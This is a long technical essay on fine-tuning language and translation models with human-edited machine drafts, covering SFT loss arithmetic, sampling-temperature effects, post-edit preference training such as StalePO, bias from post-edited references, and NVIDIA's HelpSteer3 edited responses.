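People may still like editing model drafts. After doing so in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), 58 participants said they would prefer to work that way again when personal style mattered, and 20 said they would rather write without AI. Participants believed their edits had brought the text closer to their own style. But an edited text can be closer to a person's style than the draft was and still be far from what that person would have written alone.

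## Translation models fine-tuned on human-prepared translations

A draft may leave marks on the edited text, but they matter for fine-tuning only if a model trained on that text reproduces them. Machine translation researchers have some evidence on whether this happens, from training models on post-edits and on other human translations. What a model learns also depends on which system wrote the drafts, for reasons that simple mathematics can explain.

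### How an edited draft enters the loss

SFT adjusts a model to reduce this loss:

SFT loss = −Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

The sum covers every token of the target. When the target is an edited response, these are the tokens of the final text, and the draft does not appear in the sum.

Take the corrected sentence "The committee will publish its final report early next week", in which only "committee" was new. Suppose that each word is one token and that the model gives "committee" a probability of 0.1 and each of the other nine words 0.9. With natural logarithms:

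Loss = −(9 × log 0.9 + log 0.1) ≈ 0.95 + 2.30 = 3.25

The one word the editor wrote accounts for 71% of the loss, and the nine words from the draft account for the other 29%. Whether the model learns anything from those nine words depends on where the draft came from.

### Drafts from the model being trained

Suppose the model being trained writes the drafts at temperature 1, which means that it picks each word exactly as often as its own probabilities imply. At some point in a sentence, it gives "big" a probability of 0.7 and "large" 0.3. A training example with "big" raises the model's score for "big" in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. An example with "large" lowers that score in proportion to 0.7. If nobody edits the drafts, the average push is:

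0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

The same is true of whole responses. The gradient is the direction in which training changes the model, and its average over the model's own outputs *y* is:

Σ p(*y*) × ∇log p(*y*) = Σ ∇p(*y*) = ∇1 = 0

The last step works because the probabilities always add up to 1. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) uses this identity token by token, and points out that the cancellation holds on average but not for each sample. Training on a small set of unedited drafts will therefore still change the model in random ways. The result also holds only at the start of training, because the old drafts are no longer samples from the model once it has changed.

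Now suppose that editors change half of the "large"s to "big". "Big" then makes up 85% of the targets, and the average push is:

0.85 × 0.3 − 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.15

This is the gap between how often the word appears in the edited text (0.85) and how often the model would have used it (0.70). The "big"s that editors kept add to the push along with the ones they typed, because too few "large"s remain to cancel them out.

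Selecting training examples can change a model a great deal even when nobody rewrites them. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on its own solutions to maths problems, keeping only correct ones below a length limit. The average solution length fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%.

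Zhao and colleagues show that training only on kept outputs is equivalent to a simple form of reinforcement learning in which kept outputs earn a reward of 1 and dropped outputs earn 0. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out the gradients for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which differ in whose outputs they average over and whether a reward weights them. By this logic, an editor who accepts every draft gives them all the same reward, and the average update to the model returns to zero.

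When a model is fine-tuned on edited versions of its own drafts, even careless editing helps. If the model makes a certain mistake in 20% of its drafts and the editor misses it half the time, the mistake remains in 10% of the targets, and SFT pushes the model's rate down towards 10%.

### Other models and lower temperatures

The result is different if another model wrote those drafts. Suppose the model being trained makes the same mistake only 2% of the time. SFT then raises its rate towards 10%, because the editors missed some of the other model's mistakes. The same applies to harmless habits, such as a favourite phrase or a way of opening a reply.

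Even samples from an older version of the same model may differ enough to affect training. Zhao and colleagues normally drew fresh samples during training. When they instead used fixed batches, each replaced after the equivalent of 50 training steps, solutions became only slightly shorter and accuracy fell substantially.

Temperature matters too. A temperature *T* below 1 makes likely words more likely, by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5, the model in the example would write "big" this often:

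0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

Even if editors changed nothing, SFT would push the model from 0.70 towards 0.84. That is almost the same effect as editors replacing half of the "large"s, although nobody has expressed a preference. At temperature 0, the drafts would never contain "large". Post-edited translations already tend to have a narrower vocabulary, and drafts sampled this way would probably narrow it further.

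*Tempering Does Not Commute with Diffusion* (2026) proves similar results for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise. Training on exact samples from the model does not at first push it in any systematic direction, but training on samples drawn with altered probabilities does.

This effect can be large in language models. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on their own unchecked answers to programming problems, sampled at a changed temperature and with unlikely tokens excluded. One model's success rate on a coding benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. It still rose to 48.1% when the answers were sampled at a temperature of 2 without excluding any tokens, although about 62% of them contained no usable code. Those answers were too poor to teach the model much, so it must have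 learned from the sampling settings.

This case turned out well, but developers of an edited dataset may not want sampling settings to change their model. They can limit the effect by drawing drafts from the current model at temperature 1, though people will then have some worse drafts to edit.

### Training on post-edits

In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), Berger, Exel and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model on professional post-edits. The data came from competitions at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Each example contained a source sentence, a machine draft and its post-edit. There were 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian examples from Microsoft's software texts.

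The editors had left 6.4% of the German drafts and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged, so more than half of the Russian targets were unedited machine output. In the test data, the edit rate was 0.36 for German and 0.17 for Russian.

The drafts came from other systems, so the cancellation described above does not apply. Berger and colleagues started with TowerBase, a multilingual language model not yet trained to follow instructions, and compared SFT with two kinds of preference training. IPO widens the gap in probability between the post-edit and the draft. dCPO does this too, but also applies the SFT loss to the post-edit. The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic metric, run without reference translations.

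| Translations | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Original drafts | 94.47 | 91.35 |
| Human post-edits | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| TowerBase, no fine-tuning | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| SFT | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| dCPO | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| SFT, then dCPO | 97.57 | 94.76 |

SFT brought the model to about the level of the post-edits in both languages. Much of the improvement in Russian came from fixing a basic error. TowerBase had often translated the instructions into Russian and ignored the source sentence. IPO alone did little to fix this. It can widen the gap in probability between two translations while leaving both very unlikely.

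SFT followed by dCPO scored best, and significantly better than the human post-edits. The study had no human evaluation, so this doesn't establish that the model translated better than the editors. Automatic metrics can give higher scores to machine translations that readers like less, as the experiment with published novels showed. Berger and colleagues also used a smaller version of XCOMET to decide when to stop training, which could have favoured the trained models. MetricX, which they didn't use for that decision, also ranked a model with SFT and then preference training first in each language.

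### The draft as a negative example

When a company trains on its post-edits, it usually throws the drafts away. Berger and colleagues show that this discards preference data, because a post-editor who changes a draft shows that they prefer the edited version. Preference data usually comes from asking people which of two outputs is better, and their answers can be unreliable when both are plausible.

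SFT trains on the post-edits but not on the drafts they correct. A post-edit and its draft share most of their words, so making one more likely tends to make the other more likely too. After SFT, the drafts had become more probable in both languages, and in Russian their probability rose more than that of the post-edits.

The next table covers the test sentences that editors changed. The gap is the post-edit's average log-probability per token minus the draft's. The percentages are the share of pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the post-edit than to the draft.

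| Training | German gap | German share | Russian gap | Russian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.049 | 57.8% | 0.161 | 59.5% |
| SFT | 0.073 | 61.7% | 0.133 | 57.2% |
| SFT, then IPO | 0.157 | 69.9% | 0.263 | 63.0% |
| SFT, then dCPO | 0.150 | 69.3% | 0.419 | 68.4% |

In Russian, a gap of 0.133 means that a post-edit token was about 14% more probable than a draft token. After SFT and dCPO, it was about 52% more probable. The Russian test set was small, so the slight fall in the share after SFT could be due to chance.

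Drafts should be most useful as negative examples when editors improve them only partly. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse this case mathematically. Suppose that an editor has at least a probability γ of producing the ideal response, whatever the draft. Under their assumptions:

distance of edited responses from the ideal ≤ (1 − γ) × distance of drafts from the ideal

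If γ is 0.25, editing may remove only a quarter of the distance between a draft and the ideal response. SFT trains the model to match the edited responses, so more data of the same kind would not remove the rest. Preference training can go further because it learns the direction of the edits. But this guarantee requires that the editor have some chance of reaching the ideal response from any draft. An editor who never notices a certain kind of error has no chance of reaching it from a draft that contains one.

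Misra and colleagues tested the idea on summaries and emails, with a language model playing the editor. Thorough editors applied every item on a hidden list of preferences, and partial editors applied only some. They then measured how much a thorough editor would still need to change in the trained model's output. For summaries, SFT on thorough edits cut this from 0.95 to 0.54, but SFT on partial edits only cut it to 0.93. Training on the SFT and preference losses together cut it to 0.21 with thorough edits and 0.36 with partial ones. For emails, preference training alone did best, at 0.34 with either kind of editor. Using the draft therefore helps fairly consistently, but the best way to combine it with SFT varies. Simulated editors also follow their list of preferences more faithfully than a tired annotator would.

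### The missing comparison

Berger and colleagues did not train a model on from-scratch translations of the same sentences, so their results show that post-edits are useful training data but not whether a model trained on them inherits anything from the drafts. Such a model might use a narrower vocabulary or follow English word order more closely than one trained on from-scratch translations. XCOMET probably wouldn't detect either difference, though measures like Toral's could. The drafts' influence should be easiest to see when they come from an outdated system, a case that Amazon researchers studied in 2026.

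*Fine-tuning with HED-IT* (2024) compares three sizes of a language model trained on machine-generated Italian dialogues, either unedited or corrected by people. Models trained on the corrected dialogues were better overall, but the benefit faded as the models got larger, possibly because larger models already avoid many of the faults that editors remove.

### Words with several correct translations

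Some post-edits replace a translation that would be right in another context. English "transfer" can be *Übertragung* in German for data or *Übergabe* for goods, and one company's dictionary lists 27 possible translations. Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, collected 123,518 English–German examples in which the draft used one dictionary translation and the editor changed it to another.

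SFT on these post-edits raised TowerBase's accuracy on such terms from 36.1% to 53.7%. The model used a translation from the dictionary 94.4% of the time, so it had learned the vocabulary much better than how to choose between words. In 34.4% of cases, it repeated the exact mistake in the original draft.

The model probably made these mistakes because different translation systems assign a high probability to the same wrong term. The drafts are a less likely source, since the training targets contained the corrected terms. SFT on good targets raises the probability of the right term but doesn't specifically target the wrong term that competes with it.

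Preference training singles out the editors' changes. Berger and colleagues continued training with the SFT and preference losses, applying each to the whole sentence and again to the terms alone. Accuracy rose to 56.3%, a small but statistically significant gain, with no significant loss in general translation quality. Training with an SFT loss on the terms alone, without the drafts, gave 56.1%. That gain was not statistically significant, and general quality fell, but the result suggests that some of the benefit came from concentrating on the words editors had changed. The study did not include a model that continued with ordinary SFT, so the extra training may explain part of the gains.

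### Literal references and literal models

The clearest evidence that a model learns the style of its training translations comes from work on translationese. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that fine-tuning data was the reason language models translate so literally despite being trained on vast amounts of natural text. Three expert translators examined 500 sampled pairs from a popular training set and marked wording too close to the source. In 40.4% of the English–Chinese pairs and 34.2% of the German–English pairs, they marked more than a fifth of the translation.

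These targets were reference translations from the WMT and Flores benchmarks and are not known to be post-edits. The experiment therefore tests whether a model inherits literal wording from its targets, whatever its source, but not whether machine drafts introduced that wording.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on three versions of a set of 31,621 translation pairs. The first used the original references, the second used GPT-4's translations of the source texts, and the third used references that GPT-4 had polished to sound more natural. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which the researchers treated as a sign of naturalness. COMET-QE is an automatic quality score, and the human ranks run from 1 (best) to 3.

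| Measure | Original references | GPT-4 translations | Polished references |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English–Chinese** | | | |
| Perplexity, documents | 13.8 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Perplexity, sentences | 103.3 | 104.9 | 90.0 |
| Lexical density, documents | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.522 |
| COMET-QE | 80.0 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| Average human rank | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| **German–English** | | | |
| Perplexity, documents | 15.0 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
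| Perplexity, sentences | 84.2 | 88.1 | 72.7 |
| Lexical density, documents | 0.421 | 0.424 | 0.438 |
| COMET-QE | 80.5 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| Average human rank | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The model trained on polished references was the most natural on every measure of style, and it scored higher on quality than the model trained on the original references. Perplexity and lexical density also improved for a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B. In one example, a German sentence used *aufwarten mit* ("to offer") about some amplifiers. The model trained on the original references translated this as "wait with an authenticity", while the one trained on polished references produced "deliver a level of authenticity".

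Perplexity is a doubtful measure here because GPT-4's polishing may make text more predictable to another language model by making it more machine-like, and bland sentences are predictable too. The human rankings are better evidence, since three translators also preferred the result. The comparison with GPT-4's own translations also helps, because imitating them did not bring the same improvement. GPT-4 translates literally when asked to translate, but writes more naturally when asked to polish.

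The researchers also improved both naturalness and quality by removing the 20% of references with the highest perplexity, without having GPT-4 rewrite any. Removing too many references made both worse.

If literal wording in a minority of targets can make a model noticeably more literal, the traits of post-edited text could plausibly carry over too, although they are subtler. Toral's post-edits differed in vocabulary by a few per cent from translations made from scratch, whereas Li and colleagues' translators could point to the faulty phrases.

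### When a language model does the editing

In polishing, a person writes the draft and a machine edits it, which reverses the usual arrangement. Some developers now also use machines to edit machine drafts. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a translation model whose training targets came from one system's drafts and a stronger language model's corrections. The paper notes that human post-edits are scarce and hard to collect at scale.

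Language models differ from people in what they edit. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, used a dataset of 960 English passages with human translations into 54 languages and human revisions of those translations. They had six language models edit the same unrevised translations, and scored how literal each version was.

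Human editors were slightly more likely to change a translation if it was literal (a correlation of +0.03). Every language model tended to do the opposite, keeping literal wording and revising idiomatic wording (correlations from −0.07 to −0.10).

All these correlations are tiny, and the models changed 87% to 99% of the translations, so the negative figures depend on the few they left unchanged. Human editors changed about half (the paper gives both 42.8% and 52.2%). Rewriting nearly everything is a fault in an editor, as is copying the input in a model trained to edit.

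It is less clear how the models changed the text. For all but one model, edits made translations less literal more often than more literal, which fits the improvement from GPT-4's polishing. But most models' edited versions were more literal on average than the human translations, scoring between 0.589 and 0.595 compared with 0.582 on a scale where higher means more literal. A minority of edits may have made translations much more literal, or the researchers' quality filter may have left different passages in each group.

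The different instructions could explain some of the contrast with *Lost in Literalism*. Marmonier and colleagues asked only for better quality and deliberately said nothing about style, whereas Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for natural wording. A developer who wants to keep the idiomatic phrasing in human-written responses should therefore be cautious about asking a model simply to improve them, because it may rewrite almost all of them and replace the phrases that people were paid to write.

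## Amazon's 2026 study of post-edits of an older system

Years of post-editing have left Amazon with an archive of corrections to translations from systems it no longer uses. Its translation service handles millions of segments a month, most of them short, and paying people to edit new drafts after every upgrade would be very expensive. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to use the old edits to improve a stronger model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B.

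### Better than the draft, worse than the new model

Suppose an editor fixes the punctuation in an old system's draft but leaves its stiff but correct vocabulary. The edited sentence is better than the draft, but a newer model might still write a sentence that is better than the edited one in everything except punctuation.

Dhaipule and colleagues call this the "stale preference" problem. They define a dataset as stale for a model if, in a non-negligible share of examples, the edit is better than the model's own translation on a few aspects of quality and worse on all the others.

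D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, illustrate the danger with scores out of ten. If the preferred responses in a dataset usually score 8 and the rejected ones 6, a model that already scores 9 may get worse when training makes the preferred responses more likely. This can easily happen. In UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, about 80% of the preferred responses came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B, the model D'Oosterlinck and colleagues wanted to train.

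### How close the edits stayed to the old drafts

Dhaipule and colleagues measured the edit rate between each of 24,220 Hindi post-edits and two machine translations of the same English text: the old system's draft, which the editor had seen, and GPT-OSS's translation, which the editor had not seen.

| Distance from the post-edit | Old system's draft | GPT-OSS translation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean edit rate | 0.426 | 0.517 |
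| Median edit rate | 0.379 | 0.500 |
| Segments where this version was closer | 55.3% | 23.7% |

The other 21.0% of segments were ties. The difference in means is 0.091 (paired t = 46.9), or about 0.3 standard deviations. This is far more believable than the very large effects that the Stanford figures imply.

The cause of the difference is less certain. Dhaipule and colleagues reason that the two edit rates would be similar if the editors had worked independently of the drafts, but even then one system's output could be closer to what any translator would write. The old system may have shared more of Amazon's usual vocabulary, for example. GPT-OSS's translations were also random samples at temperature 1, so they probably included some wording that no translator would have chosen.

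Unlike the Stanford researchers, Amazon had no from-scratch translations of these segments to use as a control. If from-scratch translations were also closer to the old system by 0.091, the edit rates would not be evidence of priming.

The figures also cover only edits that a classifier had selected because they made the Hindi more conversational, turned passive sentences into active ones or tidied the punctuation. The typical post-edit in Amazon's archive may be much closer to its draft than these are.

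### Imitating the edits

The classifier selected these edits because GPT-OSS needed to improve in style and fluency. Dhaipule and colleagues trained the model on them in several ways, then had each version translate 5,000 new segments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked every translation as a pass or fail in seven categories: accuracy, fluency, style, terminology, local conventions, markup and legality. The main measure was the share of segments that passed all seven.

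They also calculated BLEU, an automatic metric that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference, in this case a post-edit from the same archive. The table shows percentage-point changes in pass rates and absolute BLEU scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used form of preference training.

| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks | BLEU |
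|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 37.4 |
| SFT | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 39.1 |
| StalePO, without its token-level part | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 | 41.0 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 | 36.4 |

SFT raised BLEU by 8.4 points but raised the share of fully correct segments by only 1.8 points. The model learned to write more like the post-editors, which made it more fluent, but a fluent segment still fails if its style is wrong. SFT also lowered the pass rate for terminology by 3.3 points.

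StalePO, the method Dhaipule and colleagues developed, raised the share by 14.9 points and had the lowest BLEU score of any version. Professional translators then applied the same checks to 2,000 of the segments and found a gain of 13.8 points. They found a 37.3-point gain in fluency, much larger than the gain Claude found. The translators judged only StalePO and the untrained model, so the poor result for SFT depends on Claude's judgement.

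Company policy prevented Dhaipule and colleagues from publishing the pass rates, but the human results imply upper limits. Fluency rose by 37.3 points, so at most 62.7% of segments can have passed that check before training, and no more than that can have passed all seven checks. The share passing all seven rose by 13.8 points, to at most 76.5%, so at least 23.5% of segments still had a fault.

It is unclear whether the old edits were worse overall than GPT-OSS's own translations. The simplest test would have been to compare their scores on the seven checks, but Dhaipule and colleagues didn't report scores for the edits. The SFT results are indirect evidence, and they are mixed. Imitating the edits lowered four pass rates but raised the other three, including accuracy. SFT may also have done badly for reasons other than the quality of the edits. Every method used the same learning rate, and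 Dhaipule and colleagues describe extra tuning only for settings that SFT doesn't have.

### Learning the direction of an edit

Under Amazon's style guide, Hindi translations should use everyday English loanwords, such as *entar* for "enter". The post-edits used the formal word *darj*, but the model trained with StalePO used *entar*. Its output apparently moved further towards conversational Hindi than the post-edits did, which fits Misra and colleagues' analysis of partial edits.

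Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, demonstrated this effect with the deliberately trivial goal of producing more bold headings. The small Llama model they trained initially wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. When they instead used DPO to train the model to prefer three headings over two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. DPO changed almost nothing when both responses had three headings. Preference training can therefore take a model well beyond its examples, but it may take the model further than a person would want.

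The same approach can improve general ability. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of responses from weaker models. SFT on the better response in each pair lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

DPO worked there without any of StalePO's additions, but it did not help in Amazon's study. One possible reason is that a post-edit and its draft are too similar for DPO to be effective. In further experiments, Geng and colleagues found that a larger quality gap between the two responses in a pair generally led to a larger improvement, up to a point. They proposed light human edits of weak models' outputs as a future source of training pairs, but Amazon's results suggest that such edits may need a different training method.

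### The three parts of StalePO

DPO looks at how training changes the probability of each response:

r(response) = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

A positive r means that the response has become more likely. Leaving out a scaling factor, the loss is:

DPO loss = −log σ(r(edit) − r(draft))

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between r for the edit and r for the draft. It is 0.31 whether r is 1 for the edit and 0 for the draft, or −1 for the edit and −2 for the draft. DPO therefore treats these outcomes as equally good, although the edit, which may be inferior, becomes more likely in the first and less likely in the second.

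StalePO's first part, which comes from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, breaks the tie:

Downward loss = σ(r(edit)) − σ(r(edit) − r(draft))

The loss is now 0 in the first case and −0.46 in the second. Training reduces the loss, so it favours making both texts less likely, the draft more than the edit.

Making two texts less likely doesn't determine what the model should write instead, and it could damage translations that were already good. The second part anchors the model to its own translations. GPT-OSS translates each source text once before training, and the anchor adds a penalty if training makes that translation less likely.

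The first two parts use the total probability of a whole response, which can hide large changes in the probabilities of individual words. The third part compares the original and trained models' probabilities for every possible next token at each position in the edit and the draft. It is meant to stop the model from concentrating its probability on a few words and losing variety.

None of the three parts had much effect alone. The downward push raised the share of fully correct segments by 0.6 points and the token-level part raised it by 0.5, while the anchor lowered it by 0.2. Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three are necessary, but the push and the anchor together gained 7.4 points, half of the full improvement. They trained each version only once, and their error margins come from repeated translation with the same trained model, so a second training run could produce a different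 result.

### Lost accuracy and other limits

StalePO lowered the pass rate for accuracy by 5.4 points in Claude's judgement and 3.5 in the translators'. Most of the new errors the translators found were minor ones where some English was left untranslated. Mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. Dhaipule and colleagues say the model oversimplified. The push towards English loanwords may have gone too far, as happened to a greater degree with the bold headings.

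For Turkish, Dhaipule and colleagues used about 10,000 post-edits without filtering them for style. The share of fully correct segments rose by 4.6 points with StalePO and fell by 0.2 points with DPO. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point, so the loss in Hindi may have come from the focus on style. They did not test SFT in Turkish or have people check the results.

The method suits only edits that are better than the new model's work in some respects and worse in others. If the model is already better in every respect, it has nothing to learn from the edits. If the edits are better throughout, Dhaipule and colleagues recommend training the model to imitate them, an approach that worked well for Berger and colleagues. A developer with old edits would therefore need to compare a sample of them with the current model's output before choosing how to train.

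New edits of the current model's own drafts would avoid the problem. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to Llama 3 8B's answers, then trained Llama on the pairs of original and improved answers. This worked better than three other kinds of preference data, including pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answer without seeing Llama's. But the editor was a stronger model, so the result may not apply to human editors.

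### When edited text becomes the reference

Dhaipule and colleagues attribute StalePO's low BLEU score to the references. When an editor keeps a draft's wording, that wording ends up in the reference, so a model that makes a different but equally good choice loses points. They could not confirm this without references translated from scratch, but a mistake at the WMT conference had already provided a suitable test.

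WMT's organisers ask translation agencies to produce references from scratch. In 2020, one agency post-edited machine output instead. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021), in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, became suspicious because an anonymous online system, ONLINE-B, had the highest BLEU score for English–Czech news, although human raters much preferred CUNI-DocTransformer. The agency later acknowledged the post-editing. Kloudová and colleagues hired two professionals to translate all 1,418 segments again.

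| Measure | ONLINE-B | CUNI-DocTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating, out of 100 | 70.5 | 82.8 |
| BLEU, post-edited reference | 41.11 | 35.88 |
| BLEU, first new reference | 31.08 | 36.50 |
| BLEU, second new reference | 26.39 | 30.17 |

ONLINE-B led by 5.2 points on the post-edited reference but trailed by 5.4 and 3.8 points on the two new ones. The agency's shortcut of post-editing ONLINE-B's drafts had shifted the comparison by 9 to 11 points in that system's favour.

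The post-edited text was still a good translation. Human raters gave it 85.6, higher than either system. It kept some of ONLINE-B's errors, such as the misspelling "Endeavour" in the name of the company Endeavor. Where the source mentioned a "Taco Tuesday" dinner at someone's mansion, the editor added a preposition that turned Taco Tuesday into the name of a restaurant.

References made from a weak system's drafts can distort evaluation more. In *Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation*, Popović, Arčan and Lommel (2016) compared four older systems, using post-edits of each one's output in turn as references. Every system scored best against its own post-edits. When the references came from the system that people ranked last, BLEU ranked that system first, and BLEU scores correlated at −0.99 with the human rankings. Using all four sets of post-edits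 together raised the correlation to 0.92. These correlations come from only four systems, and a single from-scratch reference also gave a poor correlation, −0.15. But their advice to avoid post-edits of poor systems applies directly to an archive of outdated drafts.

GPT-OSS did not write the drafts behind Amazon's references, so this kind of bias would not help it directly. But an experiment on parsers, programs that label the grammar of a sentence, gives evidence that edited references favour machines more generally. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), trained students labelled 360 sentences from scratch and also corrected the output of two parsers. A different student checked each set of from-scratch labels. The table shows how often each parser's labels matched the finished versions.

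| Reference labels | Parser A | Parser B |
|---|---|---|
| Made from scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Edited from parser A's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Edited from parser B's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally on labels made from scratch, and each outscored the other on labels edited from its own output. Each also scored higher on labels edited from the other's output than on labels made from scratch, probably because the parsers shared some tendencies that the students did not change.

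Newer metrics are less sensitive to edited references. In *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) used error-free machine translations as a substitute for post-edits. With human references, BLEU ranked 73.8% of system pairs in the same order as people did, but with the machine translations this fell to 64.7%. For COMET, which learns from human judgements, the share fell only from 69.3% to 68.5%. The references never came from the systems being ranked, so the experiment did not test whether COMET favours the system that produced the draft.

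StalePO also had the lowest COMET score in Amazon's tests, at 82.9 compared with 83.6 for the untrained model. The references may not fully explain the low score, since StalePO had made the translations less accurate. Better translations did not always have low BLEU scores either. StalePO without its token-level part had the second-highest BLEU score and the second-largest gain in fully correct segments.

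Even reference translations written from scratch can be worse than model translations. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), human evaluation put the references in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Better references would therefore only partly solve Amazon's problem, and blind human ratings like those that revealed the faulty Czech reference are a safer test. The same problem arises when a developer tests a fine-tuned chatbot against held-out edited responses, because a model can score well by imitating the model that wrote the drafts.

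## Edited chatbot responses: HelpSteer3 and edits by professional writers

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset includes 14,461 chatbot responses that people edited. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected these edits and used them to train a model that edits other models' responses. The work resembled post-editing, except that the editors had to apply other people's comments instead of deciding for themselves what to change.

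### How people wrote and applied the feedback

The prompts came from public collections of conversations with ChatGPT, and more than a dozen other models wrote the responses at temperature 0. Over 7,000 annotators from more than 80 countries took part. Those who worked on science or programming needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree in the subject or experience as a software engineer. Annotators could check facts online but not use language models.

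For each response, three to five annotators wrote between 50 and 250 words of feedback, starting with a rating from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The researchers kept the three whose ratings agreed most, because outliers in the early feedback tended to be mistaken. A separate group then edited the response to address the comments.

The researchers did not send the editors responses that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, which needed no improvement, or those rated not helpful, which would have needed a complete rewrite. The edited set therefore lacks the prompts that the drafting models handled worst, which may be the ones where a human answer would teach a model most.

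Edited responses were 10% longer than the drafts on average. The increase came entirely from programming responses, where editors added comments, explanations and code for unusual cases. In the other categories, the average length changed by less than 100 characters. Wang and colleagues do not report an edit rate, and the change in length doesn't show how much editors rewrote, since an editor can replace every sentence in a response without changing its length.

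### Edits that ignored the feedback

Early in the project, many editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed. Annotators later reworked these responses, so 3,274 general and science responses have both a "bad" and a "good" edit. The main set has 6,044 responses in those categories, so the problem may have affected about half of them.

One user's prompt was "Tourism marriage". The draft explained destination weddings in eight numbered points, and an annotator commented that the one about "unique experiences" was too generic. The good edit deleted that point and changed nothing else of substance. The bad edit also deleted a point about the local economy, mentioned vendors' prices and added a paragraph on couples who marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad.

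Some users would probably prefer the bad edit, because its advice about a symbolic ceremony is useful. "Bad" here means only that the editor didn't follow the feedback, so pairs like this teach a model to follow feedback, not necessarily to write better answers.

When the research team reviewed these disagreements, it sided more often with the people who had written the feedback. The team suggests that editors had a reason to overlook problems that were hard to fix. Bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33, and deleting text is easier than writing it. The eye surgeons who edited GPT-4o's answers also deleted more often than they added. Having one person identify problems and another fix them reduces this temptation, but only if someone checks that the second person follows the comments.

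### Why the editing model copied its input

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the good edits. They gave the model the conversation, the draft and up to three comments, and trained it to produce the human edit. Although none of the human edits left a draft unchanged, the fine-tuned model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments identified clear problems.

The researchers suspect this happened because SFT calculates its loss token by token. Human editors keep most of a response, so a model can predict most of the target by copying the original.

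Take a 200-token response in which the editor replaces 20 tokens. Copying gives the right token in 180 of the 200 places. Now suppose the model has learned that one token in ten changes, but cannot tell which. Its best prediction is then a probability of 0.9 for the original token at each position, with 0.1 left for all the alternatives. If the editor's actual replacement gets a tenth of that 0.1, the loss is:

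180 × (−log 0.9) + 20 × (−log 0.01) ≈ 19 + 92 = 111

The 20 changed tokens make up 83% of the loss and the 180 copied tokens make up the rest, so training still pushes the model to learn the edits. But the edits are hard to predict because an editor could have made many other changes.

Wang and colleagues had the model choose the most likely token each time, which may have led it to copy more responses. In this example, the most likely token is always the original one, so the model would return the whole draft unchanged even though the expected number of edits is 20. Real comments indicate roughly where a change should go, which is presumably why the model copied only some of the responses.

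To stop the copying, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs in which a good edit was preferred to either a bad edit or the unchanged draft. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the editing model no longer returned responses unchanged.

A chatbot trained by ordinary SFT cannot fail in this way because its input is only the prompt, with no draft to copy. It can still learn a draft's wording from its training targets.

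### What the trained editor achieved

The main test was Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, and the score is the win rate. The middle column of the table shows scores after one trained model commented on each answer and another edited it.

| Model | Alone | With feedback and editing | After SFT on edited responses |
|---|---|---|---|
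| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |
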